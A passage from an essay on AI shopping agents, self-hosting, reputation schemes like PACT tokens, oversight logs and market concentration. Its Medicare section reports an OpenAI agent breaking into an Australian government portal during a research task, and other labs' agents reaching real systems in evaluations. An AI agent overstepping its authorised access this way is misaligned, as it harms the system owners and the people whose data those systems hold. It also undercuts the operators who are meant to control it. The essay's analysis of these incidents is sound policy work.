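The agent also needs a way to pay. Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe have each developed a limited credential that an agent can use instead of the customer's real card number. A self-hoster might get similar protection from a bank-issued virtual card with a spending cap. The shop would see an ordinary card payment, so no network would have to approve the agent, but the shop would also have no proof that an approved agent had placed the order. If shops came to expect that proof, an agent without it might have trouble checking out even with a valid card.

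### Security or rivalry

An email provider can hardly refuse all mail from Gmail, because its own customers would lose contact with much of the outside world and blame the provider. Amazon has much less to lose by refusing Muse, because its customers can open the site themselves. An agent also comes between the shop and its customer, which an incoming email does not. Modern Retail (2025) quotes Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers adapt to AI shopping, as saying that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet".

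A shop can have a financial motive for refusing agents as well as a security one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 customers send agents to a shop. Each order earns the shop £2, and a customer who visits in person also sees advertising worth 50p. If the shop admits the agents, it earns £2,000. If it refuses them and 90% of the customers come in person instead, it earns 900 × £2.50, or £2,250. Refusing the agents earns more whenever over 80% of the customers come in person, even if no agent ever causes a problem.

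Now suppose that fraud and disputes cost the shop 30p for each agent's order. Admitting the agents then earns only £1,700, and refusing them earns more if over 68% of the customers return. A shop that expects 75% to return would refuse the agents because of the fraud and admit them if the fraud stopped. A shop that expects 90% would refuse them either way. Both could truthfully cite security, so that reason doesn't show whether a shop would admit agents if the fraud stopped. Amazon is probably more like the second shop, because its customers have accounts, saved addresses and long habits of buying there. A small shop that few people would revisit has more reason to admit agents.

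How a shop treats agents that meet its security demands is better evidence. In November 2025, Modern Retail reported that Amazon had added a rule against ChatGPT-User, the bot ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. Such a rule names the bot, so it can only affect one that identifies itself. Amazon added the rule even though ChatGPT-User identified itself and was reading pages, not placing orders. Amazon restricts agents to public pages even when they identify themselves, and it asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, not to make the login safer. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

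Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and the complaint that Muse ignores Amazon's personalised pages concerns Amazon's business more than anyone's safety. Perplexity had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the terms and the bot rules also suggest a commercial motive.

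Security is still part of the dispute. An agent logged in to a shopping account can read private order histories and spend money, and a prompt injection in a product review could misdirect it. Perplexity and Meta also weakened their case by sending agents that, according to Amazon, did not identify themselves. A shop cannot easily set a spending limit or require an extra confirmation for agents if it cannot tell which visitors are agents. Security would be a poor explanation for Amazon's refusals if it also refused an agent that identified itself, never held the customer's password and asked the customer to confirm each purchase.

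Refusals aimed at rivals affect the best-known agents most, because these are the easiest to recognise and the most likely to take a shop's customers. An obscure agent on a home connection may get through because the shop has not noticed it or has no reason to care. Such refusals therefore do not push people towards large hosts the way spam filters might.

That could change if shops began to admit agents by agreement. Hendrickson's comparison with delivery apps and travel agencies suggests that each agent's operator would negotiate with each shop. Meta has lawyers, millions of potential shoppers and, as Constantin notes, an existing business partnership with Amazon. Someone running OpenClaw at home can offer Amazon only their own purchases, which Amazon already gets.

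## How a small operator can borrow or build a reputation

Someone who runs one agent at home has little bargaining power with a large shop, but can still borrow the reputation of a company that receivers already trust. People with small mail servers do this by hiring a relay, such as Amazon SES, SendGrid or Mailgun, which sends their mail from its own established IP addresses.

To set up a relay, the owner adds it to the domain's SPF record and publishes a DKIM key for it. The home server then passes each outgoing message to the relay over a password-protected connection. This connection normally avoids port 25, so it works even if the access provider blocks that port. Gmail receives the message from the relay's address, with a valid signature for the owner's domain. Replies go straight to the home server because the MX record has not changed.

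A relay centralizes only the sending of mail, while the owner keeps storage and control. The relay can read what the owner sends, including earlier messages quoted in a reply, but it does not hold the archive. An owner can switch relays by editing a few DNS records. Amazon SES charged 10 US cents per 1,000 messages in 2025, so someone sending five a day would have paid about 18 cents a year. Until Amazon had reviewed how the owner planned to use a new account, it could send at most 200 messages a day, and only to verified addresses.

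*The State of Email Infrastructure* found all three services in the SPF records of many popular domains. Those domains may use them mainly for receipts and newsletters, so the records don't show how many self-hosters send personal mail through these services.

### A remote browser as a relay

A self-hosted agent can do much the same by browsing through a company such as Browserbase. The harness stays on the owner's laptop and sends commands to a browser in the company's data centre. That browser requests each page with the company's signature, then returns the text or a screenshot.

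The browser company can see much more than an email relay can, because a website's encryption ends inside the browser, which runs on the company's machine. The company could read every page the agent opens and everything it types, including passwords, and could copy the cookies that keep it logged in. The agent's memory and the owner's files stay at home unless the agent enters them into a page.

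How much reputation the owner borrows depends on who holds the signing key. PPC Land reports that in October 2025 Amazon's AgentCore Browser signed all its customers' requests with one service key. A newcomer therefore looked the same to a website as a customer with a long clean record. Amazon planned to give each customer a separate key once the protocol matured. Separate keys would stop one customer's abuse from hurting the others, but a customer with little traffic would again lack a history. Sites could still trust a new Amazon customer more than a stranger if they thought Amazon vetted its customers well.

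### Registries that anyone can host

A registry lists agents without carrying their traffic. Cloudflare published a format for such registries in October 2025.

1. The agent's owner publishes its public key on a web domain, along with a card that gives a contact address, the agent's purpose and its expected request rate. The owner fills in the card without any outside check.
2. A curator adds the address of that key directory to a registry, which is a plain text file of such addresses. Anyone can curate one and put it on GitHub or even email it to people.
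3. A site imports the registries it trusts. Its server fetches the keys and can then recognise signed requests from the listed agents.

Cloudflare offers its own list of trusted bots in this format, along with sample code for Caddy, a free web server. A site can therefore use Cloudflare's list without being a customer, or import someone else's.

If a registry listed thousands of OpenClaw owners, a shopkeeper could make a single decision about all of them. The registry's curator would then have to do the vetting by collecting complaints from sites and removing offenders. Volunteers did similar work for email when they compiled the first blocklists. But vouching for good agents is harder, because a blocklist needs evidence only about the senders that misbehave.

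### Tokens that do not identify their holder

A registry entry for a one-person agent identifies its owner to every site the agent visits. Anonymous credentials avoid this. The best-known kind, Privacy Pass, dates from 2018, when it spared users of the anonymising network Tor some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. As Mozilla (2026) explains, a user proves something to an issuer, perhaps by solving one CAPTCHA, and receives tokens to redeem at other sites. A site can check that a token is genuine but cannot work out who received it, even by comparing records with the issuer.

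One technique for this is the blind signature. As an example with tiny numbers, suppose an issuer signs a number by raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and taking the remainder again, which should give the original number. A user wants a signature on 5 without showing it to the issuer.

1. The user picks a secret number, 2, and multiplies 5 by 2³. The result is 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. The user sends 7 to the issuer.
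2. The issuer signs 7 and returns 28.
3. The user divides 28 by the secret number and gets 14, which is a valid signature on 5.
4. The user later gives a website 5 and 14. The site cubes 14 to get 2,744, finds a remainder of 5 and accepts the token.

The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the website has seen 5 and 14. Without the secret number, nobody can connect the two pairs. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work out the issuer's private exponent and forge a signature.

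Apple uses Privacy Pass in its Private Relay service, and the search company Kagi uses it for private searches. These systems work partly because a few parties agreed in advance who would issue tokens and who would accept them. Apple also has a version for the wider web, Private Access Tokens, but it requires a device to prove that it is running software Apple approves, which an agent on a rented Linux server could not do.

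### PACT

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) would let more sites issue tokens. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* describes the aim as a system in which any site could vouch for a user and any site could set its own limits. The design took shape at a workshop in Cloudflare's London office in May 2026, where participants agreed that AI agents in browsers should count as user agents, according to Schlesinger (2026). Cloudflare announced the project in June with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify.

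*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, a July 2026 internet draft by Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, sets out the roles. An agent's first visit to an ink shop might go like this.

1. A business that already knows the user, such as a VPN service the user pays for, acts as an "anchor". It gives the user's browser a small number of endorsements.
2. The agent arrives at the shop. The shop's "moderator", which can be the shop itself or a service it shares with other sites, names the anchors it trusts.
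3. The browser exchanges one endorsement for a credential. A cryptographic proof shows that the endorsement came from one of the trusted anchors without revealing which.
4. The credential contains a hidden counter. On each visit, the moderator learns only whether the counter is high enough, and can raise or lower it in response to the agent's behaviour.
5. Each visit uses up the credential, and the moderator normally returns an updated one. To cut the agent off, it keeps the replacement.

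The counter comes from an earlier design called Anonymous Credit Tokens. In November 2025, Cloudflare and Google were already exploring the design as a way to limit AI agents' request rates, according to Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) notes that withholding the replacement takes effect immediately, so a site doesn't have to wait for a credential to expire.

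An agent can carry its user's credentials, or its operator can become an anchor and vouch for all its agents. Carrying the user's credentials suits self-hosters much better, because the site then assesses the user's standing regardless of who runs the harness. This should be simplest for an agent that drives the browser on its user's laptop, because that browser already holds the endorsements. A new browser on a rented server would start with none.

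The user is also held responsible for what the agent does. If a prompt injection makes the agent misbehave on a site, the user may lose some of their own access the next time they visit without the agent. Schlesinger and colleagues would allow separate anchors and credentials for agents, which should prevent this. But sites could then require an anchor that vouches for agents, and a home user might struggle to find one outside the large hosts.

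The day after the announcement, rud.is (2026) called PACT a new version of Web Environment Integrity, Google's abandoned plan for browsers to prove to websites that they were running approved software. Its main objection was that a few large companies would decide who could issue tokens. The July draft partly addresses this by letting moderators choose which anchors to trust and letting anchors rely on anything from a paid account to a CAPTCHA. But a small anchor cannot make a large moderator accept it.

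rud.is also predicted that tokens would gradually become compulsory without anyone deciding that they should. As more honest visitors carry tokens, each site has a better reason to suspect those who don't. In a companion draft, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *MoLE Protocols*, suggest that browsers should sometimes decline at random to show an optional credential, so that sites have to keep a working route for visitors without one. That would keep the route open, but a site could still fill it with CAPTCHAs.

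### Payment and deposits

An agent that pays for access doesn't need a track record. Under the x402 payment standard, when an agent requests a page, the site answers with a price and the web's response code 402, which means "payment required". If the price is within the budget its owner has set, the agent's wallet authorises the payment and the agent repeats the request with proof. The site checks the proof and sends the page.

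Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, reports that Cloudflare announced wallets for agents on 4 August, with identity optional. Cloudflare gives the example of a non-profit data provider that blocks visitors who exceed its rate limit unless they pay to cover the extra load.

Payment can also make up for lost advertising income, which a good reputation cannot. The shop in the earlier example would earn £2,000 if it admitted 1,000 agents and £2,250 if it refused them, so a fee of just over 25p an order would make admitting them worthwhile.

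A deposit would cost honest users less. The agent's wallet might set aside £5 for a shop and get it back after 30 days unless the shop reported abuse. An attacker would lose £5 with each identity, while an honest user would only have the money tied up for a month. Someone independent would have to settle disputes, since a shop that could keep the deposits would have a motive to report abuse that hadn't happened.

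### Four tests

A home agent that makes 40 requests a day has far too little traffic to qualify for Cloudflare's list. An alternative has to work for that agent without working equally well for an attacker who wants thousands of identities. It also matters who issues the proof of good standing, and whether an honest owner can regain it after losing it by mistake.

| Route | Works at 40 requests a day? | Can an attacker get it in bulk? | Who issues it? | If the issuer or site withdraws it by mistake |
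|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote browser | Yes, while customers share a key | By opening many accounts | The browser company | The owner has to find another browser company |
| Key registry | Yes, if the curator sets no minimum | Keys are free, so the curator has to limit entries | Any curator | Other registries may still list the agent |
| PACT | Yes, within the starting allowance | By buying or farming accounts | Any anchor the moderator trusts | The user needs another endorsement, or a CAPTCHA |
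| Payment | Yes, for a few cents | Yes, at full price | A wallet or payment provider | The owner needs another wallet |

PACT's starting allowance may be very small. Schlesinger and colleagues point out that an attacker with *E* endorsements can make *X* × *E* requests if each endorsement is good for *X* requests before the moderator cuts it off. Suppose the ink shop can tolerate 10,000 page views from one attacker. If it trusts only anchors that sell subscriptions, and an attacker can afford 20 endorsements, each credential can start with 500 page views. If it also trusts anchors that vouch for free email accounts, and the attacker can collect 2,000 endorsements, the allowance has to fall to five. Paying subscribers also get only five, because the moderator cannot see which anchor vouched for them.

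Good behaviour raises the allowance, but someone who buys ink once a year will hardly ever benefit from that at a single shop. A moderator shared by thousands of shops would help, because an agent's good conduct at one would count at all the others. Small agents therefore have the most to gain from large moderators. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that moderators benefit from scale, and Mozilla calls shared ones a centralisation risk, though each site can choose its own moderator. Even if many businesses vouch for users under PACT, very few could end up deciding how much allowance good conduct earns. Cloudflare, which already screens visitors for many sites, would be an obvious candidate for that role.

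Attackers could also buy spare endorsements from other people. rud.is predicts that a market in tokens will form and that issuers will respond by tying tokens to approved hardware. The hidden counter limits the value of each purchased endorsement, so the market might stay small. But if issuers did require approved hardware, many agents on rented servers could no longer use tokens.

Whether a price deters abuse depends on how much the abuser earns. At a tenth of a cent per request, the home agent would pay about $15 a year. A scraper would pay $10,000 for ten million pages and might well give up. A thief testing stolen passwords might continue, because if one attempt in 5,000 succeeded and each took one request, a working account would cost $5 and could easily be worth more. Shops would still need other defences at the login page.

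Privacy makes mistakes harder to correct under PACT. The owner of a blocked mail server can tell Microsoft which address to review. A PACT moderator cannot look up a user's record, because the system prevents it from connecting one visit with the next. A wrongly blocked user can only start again with another endorsement, which anchors have to ration to keep endorsements valuable. If the moderator serves many sites, the user may lose access to all of them in the meantime.

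Anyone who stole an anchor's key could produce unlimited endorsements. Moderators would have to drop that anchor, and honest users who relied on it would lose their endorsements too. Moderators might also be slow to notice the theft, since they can't see which anchor abusive visitors used. Mozilla proposes private statistics that would give each anchor an overall abuse score, but the July draft has only a placeholder for their description.

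### Effects on the five steps

Relays and remote browsers could break only the fourth step, because they let a small operator pay to use a large company's reputation without moving the mailbox or the harness.

PACT challenges the second step, that receivers have to judge the operator, because a site would judge the user's standing instead. The starting allowance also weakens the third step, since a newcomer would get some access before building any record. Registries weaken the third step only if their curators admit quiet agents and sites import their lists. Payment weakens the first step by making abuse less profitable, and it gives small operators access at the same price per request as large ones. None of these routes directly stops sites from tuning their filters to the large hosts, but sites would have less reason to if they regularly saw well-behaved traffic from small operators.

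Only the relay has a long record with small operators. Privacy Pass is widely used, but mostly inside systems whose operators already trust one another. PACT was not live as of 31 July (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*), and Schlesinger and colleagues describe its protocols as "not final". The IETF has set up a mailing list for the work, an early step in making a standard.

PPC Land reported in October 2025 that Cloudflare was handling more than a billion 402 responses a day. A 402 response is a demand for payment, so the figure does not show how many visitors paid. Cloudflare had introduced charges for AI crawlers that July, and much of the total probably went to crawlers rather than personal agents.

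## What concentration would do for oversight

Relays, registries and anonymous tokens could let many people keep running their own agents. Police, regulators and victims would then have more operators to deal with when an agent caused harm. If most agents ran on a few hosts, a victim would know whom to call, and the host could stop the agent and look up what it had done. Governments may therefore come to prefer large hosts even if websites learn to accept small operators.

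### Identifying, watching and stopping an agent

If an agent looking for a doctor's appointment reserves every free slot at a clinic overnight, the clinic needs to find out whose agent it is, get someone to stop it and learn what went wrong. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed tools for these jobs in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). An identifier shows that an agent was involved, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring lets somebody notice the bookings as they happen, and an activity log lets an investigator reconstruct them afterwards. Each tool can be more or less intrusive. A log, for example, could record only that the agent opened a booking page at 2.14 a.m., or everything the agent read there.

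An agent can have an identifier without running on a large host. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each system gets a permanent number and a public record of its model and the person who operates it. The owner of an OpenClaw agent could register it similarly. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), also by Chan and colleagues, recommends limited trials of IDs, mainly where AI systems move money or contact people. A payment service might limit requests from agents without IDs but should still serve them. Self-hosters would then keep some access even if they stayed anonymous.

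An ID is most useful if someone responds when a victim looks it up. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later proposal from Chan and others, adds incident reports and rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions. It also raises the question of who should respond when an agent runs on its user's own hardware. At a large host, staff could suspend the account and release the clinic's slots within minutes. The owner of a home agent might be asleep, and the clinic could do little except block an IP address.

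*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their own activity in detail, which makes them in some ways easier to follow than human agents. Any harness can keep such a record, but if it runs at home, the owner or an intruder who takes over the machine can delete it. A host can keep its logs where neither the user nor the agent can reach them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) draws on 23 experts to identify what a security incident report should contain. Their suggestions include the agent's memory and when the agent used it, the tools it called, and how much autonomy it had. A host could supply most of this from its own systems.

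In the earlier example of 1,000 users, an investigator who wanted everyone's logs would have to approach two companies and 350 self-hosters. But those companies supplied the models for 300 of the self-hosters, so they had also received those agents' prompts. Model suppliers can therefore provide some of the oversight without running the harness.

Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. About two-thirds had used AI for attack tools such as malware. Anthropic found that how dangerous users were was related to the techniques they asked for, but not to whether they used the API or Claude Code. It expects those requests to become less revealing as attackers build harnesses, software that chains the stages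 of an attack together. A supplier that sees only the requests has to infer how the harness combines them, but a company that ran the harness could observe this directly.

### The Medicare breach

A company with a full view of its agent can still miss what the agent does or be slow to report it. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Its task was to research medical spending, and it had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

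| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
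| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber authorities learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or personal information. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calling the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

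OpenAI ran the model and the harness and kept the logs, so oversight was as centralized as it could be, and it still took up to eight weeks to find the breach. Without central logs, though, perhaps nobody would have found it. OpenAI discovered it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A self-hoster would be unlikely to go back through old logs after a task that seemed to have gone well.

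OpenAI then waited another 29 days. It said it wanted to investigate and give a full account, according to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It had emailed the notice to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the government took nine more days to tell its own senior officials. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by almost four weeks, but Services Australia would still have waited 57 days.

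OpenAI also decided which incidents were serious enough to disclose. The breaches also affected a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and Victoria's health department. OpenAI judged that the Institute of Health and Welfare incident did not meet its criterion for disclosure because the activity seemed consistent with public access. An outside regulator might well have wanted to hear about an agent that tried and failed to get non-public medical data.

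Other companies have had similar incidents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, but had not named them as of late September. Because these agents were under test, the incidents are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would break into a system, but better evidence of how companies behave when they find something embarrassing in their own records.

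The victims may also be unable to tell whom to call. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) examines OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd behaviour in one of its evaluations. Nobody knew who was responsible until the two investigations connected, because the traffic carried no standard way to identify OpenAI. Concentrating agents with a few large hosts would give investigators fewer suspects, but the hosts would still have to identify their traffic.

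Australia plans an AI regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. The government has accepted 18 recommendations, one of which suggests making it an offence to fail to prevent harm by a model. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the proposals only ask officials to consider deadlines for reporting and do not create a duty to report. Legislation is due in 2027.

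Such rules would be much easier to enforce against five hosts than against 50,000 people running OpenClaw on their laptops. But the regulator would need its own inspectors and access to the logs. If it relied on the hosts' reports, it could learn of the next breach as late as Services Australia did.

### Attackers outside the large hosts

Attackers don't have to use a company that monitors them. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), on attacks by people who use AI agents. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the agency described a "marked" increase in such attacks across sectors. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers had paired software designed for authorised security tests with "cheap, capable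 open models or illegal API resellers".

Open models weaken central oversight more than resold access does. If attackers run an open model on their own machines, no supplier receives their prompts or can close their account. If they buy access from a reseller, their requests still reach a large supplier, which may recognise the attack and ban the account. But the account does not identify the attacker, who can buy another from the reseller, so bans make an attack more expensive without ending it.

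Large hosts would therefore oversee mainly people who don't mind being overseen. This oversight would still be useful, because an honest owner's agent can do damage by mistake or after a prompt injection. It would do little about deliberate attacks. To counter those, the NCSC advises getting basic security right. It found that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools, though faster and cheaper to use, gave them no new capability.

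Concentration could make attackers easier to pick out, but it could also lead websites to turn away honest agents that don't come from large hosts. Suppose that 1,000 agents visit a bank's website, 10 of them are malicious, and none of those 10 come from a large host. If 65% of the honest agents come from large hosts, about 347 honest agents remain among the unrecognised visitors, and 2.8% of that group are malicious. If 95% do, only about 50 honest agents remain, and the malicious share rises to 17%. The bank then has far more reason to refuse every agent it doesn't recognise, even though the number of attackers is the same and most of the agents it refused would be honest.

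Other companies could monitor agents that people run themselves. *Visibility into AI Agents* considers how providers of computing power and online services could apply its measures to these agents. For example, a cloud company could suspend a rented server after a complaint. That would reach many OpenClaw users, since about half of the exposed copies in March ran on three Chinese clouds. It would not reach a model running on someone's home computer, an arrangement that gives a careful owner the most privacy but also gives an attacker the most cover.

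### The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's hosted email

An intruder who breaches a host that can see and control many accounts may gain the same power over them. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read mail that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, investigated the intrusion in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

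After a customer logs in, Microsoft's systems issue a token, a signed file that lets the customer's software open the mailbox. The hackers had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so they could make their own tokens without anybody's password. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made Microsoft's business mail service accept it too. The hackers could use the key and the flaw to open essentially any mailbox on that service worldwide. Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier, but it had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after the manual process caused an outage.

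The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion on 15 June using an alert it had written itself. The alert relied on a detailed log of who had opened which messages. Microsoft had the logs in one place, but its customer noticed the intrusion first. Customers on cheaper plans could not have used the same method, because the log was then available only with a more expensive licence.

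A host may still be safer for its average user than running an agent at home. Suppose that every home agent has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, while a host with a million users has a 0.5% chance of one that exposes them all. If a million people run their own agents, about 20,000 suffer a break-in every year. The host's average is 5,000 a year, but in most years no one is exposed, and occasionally all million are. Ten hosts with 100,000 users each and the same 0.5% risk would have the same average, and no single break-in would expose more than 100,000 people. But smaller hosts may not be able to match the larger one's security.

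Copies of one harness running in a million homes can share a flaw, such as vulnerability to prompt injection. But a single signing key usually gives access to accounts at only one company. The hackers of 2023 also chose their victims, so the average risk is a poor guide to the risk for an ambassador or a journalist. As well as reading someone's data, an intruder with access to their agent could use it to send mail as its owner or spend the owner's money.

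The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating another series of intrusions. An independent body of this kind would matter much more if a few hosts held most people's agents.

### What a host can read and hand over

To oversee an agent, a host needs much of the access that makes the host a threat to privacy. An email provider can see a customer's messages and a bank can see payments, but a personal agent may have access to both, along with its owner's calendar, medical appointments and job search. Its memory may also hold conclusions that its owner never wrote down.

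Governments can order a host to hand over the data it holds. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid order can obtain data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever they store it, and a court can forbid the company to tell its customer. Private litigants can get records too. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. In November, she ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

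Police can also seize a home computer, but its owner will usually notice. The owner is less likely to notice data being taken if the agent uses a rented model, whose supplier may store the prompts, or a rented server, whose disk the hosting company can copy. Only an agent that runs a local model on the owner's device keeps its memory entirely at home, and even then Google may hold the original emails.

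Real-time monitoring can easily become surveillance. If a government ordered it, a host could use the software that searches agents' activity for malware to search for plans to attend a protest. If two companies hosted most agents, two orders would cover most of the population. Searching self-hosted agents the same way would require getting into thousands of separate machines or ordering the model suppliers to search.

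Some oversight needs less information than this. The clinic in the first example needs a way to stop the agent, but not the patient's name or the rest of the agent's diary. Hashed user identifiers let a website act against one account without learning whose it is, although a host that knows the owner could still be forced to identify them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves open when an ID should link to information about the user, and warns that attackers might use IDs to target particular agents and their owners. Experts consulted for *Beyond Predictable Paths* worried that incident reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system, which would be valuable to them if it held pieces of many agents' memories.

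### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets a company run software on its own machines without being able to read the data inside. A hosted agent could use it roughly as follows.

1. The processor encrypts the memory of the virtual machine that holds the agent, using a key that the host cannot read.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip.
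3. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software the host has published.
4. If they match, the phone sends the virtual machine the key to the user's data.

Apple uses a similar design for Private Cloud Compute, which runs some of its AI features, and publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect. Meta's planned version of Muse, encrypted with a key that only the user holds, would serve the same purpose. An attacker with a forged login like those of 2023 could not read such an agent's memory without the key, which would still be on the user's phone. A host that received a court order could hand over only encrypted files.

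The protection has gaps. The model must run under the same protection, or the prompts will be readable as soon as they leave the virtual machine. The agent's emails still reach an ordinary mail provider, and its orders still reach a shop. The user also has to trust the chip. In October 2025 researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, which would stop most outsiders but not the host, or a government that could compel the host to help.

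A government can also use the law to weaken the encryption. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new users in Britain, after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access. With few hosts, a government has few companies to pressure, and any company that gives in changes the protection for all its users in that country at once.

Confidential computing also removes much of the oversight that made large hosts attractive. If OpenAI had been unable to read its agents' records, it could not have searched them for the Medicare breach. One compromise would be to put a monitor like Muse's Sentinel inside the encrypted machine and let it release only alerts. It could block an attempted break-in and report the time and target without revealing anything else about the user's affairs. The rules for those alerts would determine how much the host and the state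 could learn. Most users can't judge such rules from a matching fingerprint, so outside auditors would have to read the monitor's code each time the host changed it.

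## What concentration would do to market power

A company that screens agents for security can also turn away a competitor's agent or charge it for entry. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether the company is acting out of caution or self-interest, as with Amazon's refusals. If a few hosts ran most agents and a few companies screened most websites, users and businesses would have fewer ways around a bad decision or a high price.

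### How a security rule can raise prices

Many security rules cost an operator about the same however many users it has. Suppose shops begin to require a yearly audit that costs £60,000. A host with a million users pays 6p per user, while a managed host with 1,000 users pays £60 per user. If their other costs per user are equal, the large host can charge each user almost £60 a year above its costs before the small one can profitably undercut it. Someone who hosts a single agent would pay the whole £60,000. The rule would favour the large host even if the shops had a good reason for it and did not intend that effect.

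Discretion over which agents to admit can have a similar effect without any published rule. A small host that doesn't know why a website refused its agents can't fix the problem or promise customers that it won't recur. A company that controls entry and also runs an agent can favour its own, perhaps by asking rival agents for extra confirmations. It can also charge rivals more for entry than they can afford.

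### Gmail and political mail

The longest dispute over large email providers' discretion to filter mail concerns political messages. In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues tested Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo during the 2020 US election. They created 102 email accounts and subscribed them to mail from two presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates. The accounts received 318,108 emails from July to November. The researchers left 22 accounts at each service untouched so that user behaviour would not affect the filtering.

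In those accounts, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails as spam but only 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook marked 95.8% of Democratic emails as spam and 75.4% of Republican ones. Yahoo's spam rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic emails.

To check whether Gmail marked more Republican emails as spam because of their content, the researchers matched emails from the two parties that had similar topics or similar features, such as length, links and capital letters. Gmail's gap remained above 40 points in every comparison. But the matching could not rule out differences in sender reputation, because the researchers did not know how often other people had reported each campaign's mail or how the campaigns had obtained their address lists.

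In another group of accounts, the researchers repeatedly moved campaign mail from the spam folder to the inbox. Gmail then marked only 5.3% of Republican emails and no Democratic ones as spam, while Outlook's filtering hardly changed. A filter designed to hide one party's mail would probably not have adapted so readily. Iqbal and colleagues saw no reason to suspect deliberate bias and suggested that the filters might have learned from voters who marked campaign mail as spam.

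The study is better evidence of error. Every account had signed up for the mail, yet Outlook sent most of both parties' messages to spam. Few people check their spam folders often enough to correct such mistakes.

### The lawsuit and the FTC's warning

The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022. It alleged that Gmail had stopped diverting RNC mail to spam once the RNC sued, and that Google's own data showed an acceptable complaint rate. The trial judge was not persuaded by the suggestive timing and dismissed the case. He described the RNC's claims as "pure speculation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026).

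The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 January 2026, on grounds that *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter* (Goldman, 2026) describes. The judges declined to treat Google as a common carrier, a business such as a railway that must serve everyone. They noted that the RNC was not a Gmail customer and only sent mail to people who were. They also warned that a duty of care towards senders could discourage useful spam filtering.

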